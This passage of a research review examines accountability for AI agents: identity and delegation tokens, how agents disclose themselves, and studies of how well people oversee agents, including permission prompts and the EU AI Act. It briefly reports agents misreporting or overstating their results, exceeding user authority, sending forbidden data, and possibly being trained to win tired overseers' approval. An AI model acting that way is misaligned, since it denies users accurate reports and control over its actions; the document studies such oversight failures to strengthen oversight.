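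These IDs would have to withstand an attacker who alters an ID in transit, forges one in somebody else's name or attaches a genuine one to a different agent. Otherwise, investigators could blame an innocent user. In the paper's example, a scammer's agent creates several others, on different companies' systems, to make fraudulent phone calls. Police could follow the linked IDs back to the original agent and its user. The authors acknowledge that the police might also manage this by tracing internet addresses, in which case the IDs would only save time. They recommend limited experiments, mainly where agents contact people or make large payments, which probably would not include a $480 invoice. They think services should still accept agents without IDs.

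IDs are useful only if other companies recognise them. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan, Wei and colleagues point out that some other tools help even if few organisations adopt them. These include "oversight layers", which let a person reject an agent's action, and "rollbacks", which undo actions. The firm in the example would probably rather be able to reverse its 40 payments than have a perfect record of them.

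The same paper warns about certificates, which could form part of an agent's ID. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often didn't check them. A 2009 study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. Certificates for agents could mislead people in the same way if nobody checks the certifiers.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), which Chan co-authored, extends the protocols that let people authorise one online service to use their account on another. Its system uses three digital tokens. One identifies the user and another the agent. The user signs the third, which authorises that agent to act for them and can include limits and an expiry date. A bank could check the tokens before making a payment and enforce a spending limit itself, so the limit would hold even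 if the agent ignored its instructions. With a weekly limit of $2,000, the bank would have refused the fifth invoice.

The tokens can also carry information about what the agent can't do. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose text-only agent logs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials. The portal provides a patient's full records, including a specialist's video assessment, which the agent can't process. The agent makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the agent's token had listed this limit, the portal could have asked for a human to review the video. The information would directly help someone who relies on the agent, which the 2024 measures rarely do.

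### How many agents identify themselves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Only seven published the stable technical details that websites need to recognise them, and six used settings that made their traffic look like it came from a person's browser. Only ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signed its requests so that websites could verify where they came from.

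Some developers don't think their agents should have to be distinguishable from human users. Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser agent, argues that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch content for a user, and so need not obey the instructions that websites publish for automated visitors. Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent, and filed a complaint in 2025.

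Records for users are a little more common. Ten of the 30 agents provided detailed traces of their actions along with their written reasoning, and another six showed summarised reasoning without detailed records of tool use. Twelve had no usage monitoring, or only told users when they had reached their usage limit. Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and correspondence with developers and did not test the agents, so the survey may have missed companies' internal logs, which a user or an injured third party would also have trouble finding out about.

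Technical standards are also incomplete. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched an initiative on agent standards in 2026, and a Chinese national committee is drafting standards for agents' identity codes. But *AI Identity* (2026), a review of existing standards, finds that none ready for use lets every service involved verify a chain of delegation back to the original person. If one agent passes a task to a second, which passes it to a third, the last service in the chain may be unable to tell reliably whose task it is.

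Even with a single agent, the records can identify the wrong party. The review notes that the most common authorisation protocol assumes a human is present to give consent, so an agent may reuse its user's credentials. For security incident reports, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends documenting which tools an agent used and under whose identity it made each request. Without this documentation, if the invoice agent had logged in as the firm's bookkeeper, the bank's records would show the bookkeeper making all 40 payments.

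## How well people oversee the agents they use

Logs, monitors and identifiers protect users only if somebody pays attention to them and acts in time. Human oversight means people monitoring, checking, correcting or stopping an automated system. Long before AI agents existed, researchers questioned how well people could do this. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating the routine part of a job leaves the operator to deal with the failures but takes away the practice they need to do so.

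In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, which then failed. Participants who had lost track of the situation took longer to decide without the system, and people kept track better when they had kept more control. Endsley and Kiris mainly blamed the change from working actively to watching passively, and people who use AI agents often don't watch them work at all.

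### What developers check

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 software developers who regularly used coding agents. Most were very experienced programmers, and twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers described four kinds of oversight. Before giving the agent a task, they set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete. They worked out a plan with it, sometimes watched it work, and reviewed the result afterwards.

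The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues studied in the summer of 2025 rarely watched the agent work, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. The researchers suspect this was because the developers split their work into small tasks that the agent finished quickly and they could check at the end. This explanation is less reassuring now that agents can take on a week's work at a time.

Developers varied widely in how carefully they reviewed the agent's work. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Many took shortcuts, such as skimming, treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least about. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming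 language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

These shortcuts are often sensible, since nobody can check everything, and the interviews can't show how many mistakes the shortcuts let through. But an agent's plan and final report are weak evidence of what it did. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

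Users seem to know that they miss things. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) identified 23 types of failure from Reddit posts, such as agents exceeding their authority or misreporting what they had done, and then asked 73 experienced users about them. The failures users considered most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. These are opinions, though, and measuring what people actually miss requires giving them work with known mistakes.

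### Mistakes without a warning sign

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was either correct, defective in a way that made the automatic checks fail, or defective in a way that the checks didn't catch. Participants readily identified the faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed the defects that the checks didn't catch, while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it.

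In earlier interviews by the same team, one user described checking an agent's work at first and then becoming "mindless" once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another started checking again after an AI cited an article that did not exist. Paying less attention to a system that usually succeeds is reasonable, up to a point, but the user's attention then depends on visible failures. As agents improve, visible failures may become rarer while silent ones remain.

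In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to build a display that would make agents easier to oversee. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, and began with Magentic-UI, an interface that shows a web-browsing agent's steps as text and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one. Only three of those six users noticed, and none of the three got the right answer.

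The team then tried three ways of summarising the agent's work. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between types of summary, so the comparison wasn't fair. But people often defended a wrong answer by saying the agent's process looked reasonable, and it's easy to see a reasonable process in a flowchart and miss the mistake.

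For the last study, the researchers built the requirements and assumptions into a new interface. Each participant judged four answers with it and four with the original display, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, which is two more correct judgements out of 48. The detailed figures imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers.

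With the new interface, people who caught a mistake took about 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 before. But people's confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.64 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale. With so few participants, that increase is only just distinguishable from chance. If it is real, the new interface made people more confident in their mistakes without reducing how many they made.

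Oversight may do more good before the agent starts. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising agents on live websites, with 48 participants. Strategies built around a plan were associated with fewer problematic actions by the agent, but without equally strong gains in people's ability to step in once such an action was visible. Chen and colleagues conclude that the interface has to show people which moments need a decision, and that involving them more is not enough. The finding about plans fits the developers' habit of putting effort into planning, but it doesn't justify their assumption that the agent will follow the plan.

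### What a 97% approval rate shows

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or send a message. Users who have approved a long series of harmless requests may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. In a 2026 post, Anthropic reported that users of its own products approve 97% of permission prompts, though the company has an interest in the results.

A 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that a user is rubber-stamping requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and the user refuses 30. A careful user's refusals could include all 10 harmful requests, while a user who refused at random would stop only 0.3 harmful requests on average. To tell these users apart, we would need to know which requests were harmful.

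Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that experienced users let the agent act without asking more often than new users did, but also interrupted it more often. Instead of approving each step, they may step in when something looks wrong. That could be better oversight if they notice when to step in, but usage data can't show whether they do. The experienced group may also leave out people who gave up because they found agents hard to supervise.

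Experiments can measure how well people oversee agents because the researchers decide which requests are harmful. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoice data into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

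| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

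Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The extra benefit of organising that information could be due to chance. Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They did so in a short session where half of all requests were unsafe, and someone who sees one unsafe request in a hundred may well be less alert.

The better displays also have a drawback that grows when harmful requests are rare. If the rates in the table held for the 1,000 requests above, the best display would stop about three more harmful actions than the short description. It would also lead users to refuse about 58 more harmless ones, and each decision would take twice as long. This tradeoff is probably worthwhile for bank transfers but not for renaming files.

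### Fewer prompts, or none

One response is to ask people to approve only the actions that matter most. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority advises organisations to require approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that users have set themselves. Microsoft has argued that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person. This makes good use of limited attention, but something has to decide which actions are risky. Sending a file to an approved auditor wouldn't look risky, and neither would any one of 40 small payments on its own, so that decision has to take account of what the agent has already done.

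Alternatively, users could settle most questions in advance. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, with dozens of messages an hour. Approving every reply would defeat the agent's purpose, and reviewing only overall patterns afterwards would be too coarse to protect, say, a colleague's unpublished results. They propose that the user give the agent rules and values, along with conditions for referring a decision back, then inspect what it did and refine the rules.

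People may be unwilling to commit themselves in this way. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested standing rules with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each person supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved actions one at a time, and a second relied on a model to review them. The third set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

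The group with rules did worst, blocking 20.1 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than the group that approved each action and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. Users had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. Yan can't isolate the reason because the three systems differed in several ways. Participants also never got to revise their rules after seeing the results, though such revision is an essential part of what Baum and colleagues propose.

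Anthropic argues for letting a model review agents' actions, and reports that automated review matched or beat manual review in its own comparison. That is plausible, since software doesn't get bored after hundreds of requests. But Anthropic sells agents and benefits when customers accept fewer interruptions, so independent comparisons are stronger evidence. Yan's figures imply that people who reviewed every action blocked five to six percentage points more overreach than the automated reviewer, a gap small enough to be chance. On this evidence, neither method is clearly better. Automated review saves effort, but it also removes the user from decisions that may depend on their own preferences.

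### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from Bainbridge's irony that people who delegate their work lose the practice they need to judge the result. Overseers also have to follow a long, fast stream of plans and actions, which tires them and encourages quick approval.

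Mitchell and colleagues also raise the possibility that training makes this worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success without checking their quality, they may train agents to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans. People would then be even less likely to check carefully, and their approvals would become even less informative.

The evidence that people oversee agents badly is much stronger than the evidence that overseeing agents weakens their skills. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on other kinds of automation, developers' accounts of their own declining attention, and early brain-activity measurements of people writing essays with a language model. They also rely on an interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which Passi co-wrote. In the experiments on permission prompts and agent displays described above, sessions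 lasted an hour or less, so they can't show whether anyone's skills declined over months of use.

Chan and co-authors suggest that developers could add steps that slow users down at important points, such as having them write down their own view before they see the agent's. They also suggest that employers could plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. Employers could also ensure that the person checking the work doesn't benefit from approving it.

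Planted errors seem especially useful because they would provide the missing evidence. A company could track how many its reviewers catch over a year, and compare reviewers who still do some of the work unaided with those who don't. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse in performance reviews. Reviewers might also learn to look for the kinds of errors that are planted and miss other kinds.

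Optimists expect people to learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise partway through a longer plan. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Their reply is only partly convincing, because Anthropic's experienced users did change how they supervise agents, which is some evidence of adaptation. But people adapt best when they find out about their mistakes, and they can't do that when defects go unnoticed.

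Others think the problem lies in the tools, and that clearer explanations and fuller logs would fix it. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and several of their proposals are tools. But they object that explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust, and that no interface can relieve the exhaustion that follows a long session. The experiments support both sides to some extent. More information considerably helped the reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' study, while Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' redesign mostly made people faster and more confident.

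A more radical view is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers have aligned AI systems to reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such alignment yet, and that training on human preferences can reward fluent, agreeable output over output that invites scrutiny. They add that users' needs may conflict. In the aquarium task, prices varied by day, and the three users who noticed wanted to handle this differently, by using the average, the maximum or only weekend prices. Even a well-aligned agent could not have known which to use without asking. Better alignment could still greatly reduce how much people need to check, which would relieve much of the fatigue that worries Mitchell and colleagues.

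### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or override its output and intervene in its operation. This requirement would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants, but not most everyday uses of a coding agent.

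The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment to the Act postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

Mitchell and colleagues complain that rules of this kind list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether anyone can realistically do it at every decision. A recruiter who has been trained on automation bias and has the power to overrule a hiring agent could still approve hundreds of plausible rejections a day without spotting the unfair ones. Testing the recruiter with some rejections already known to be wrong would reveal much more about the quality of the oversight than a record that a person had approved each rejection.
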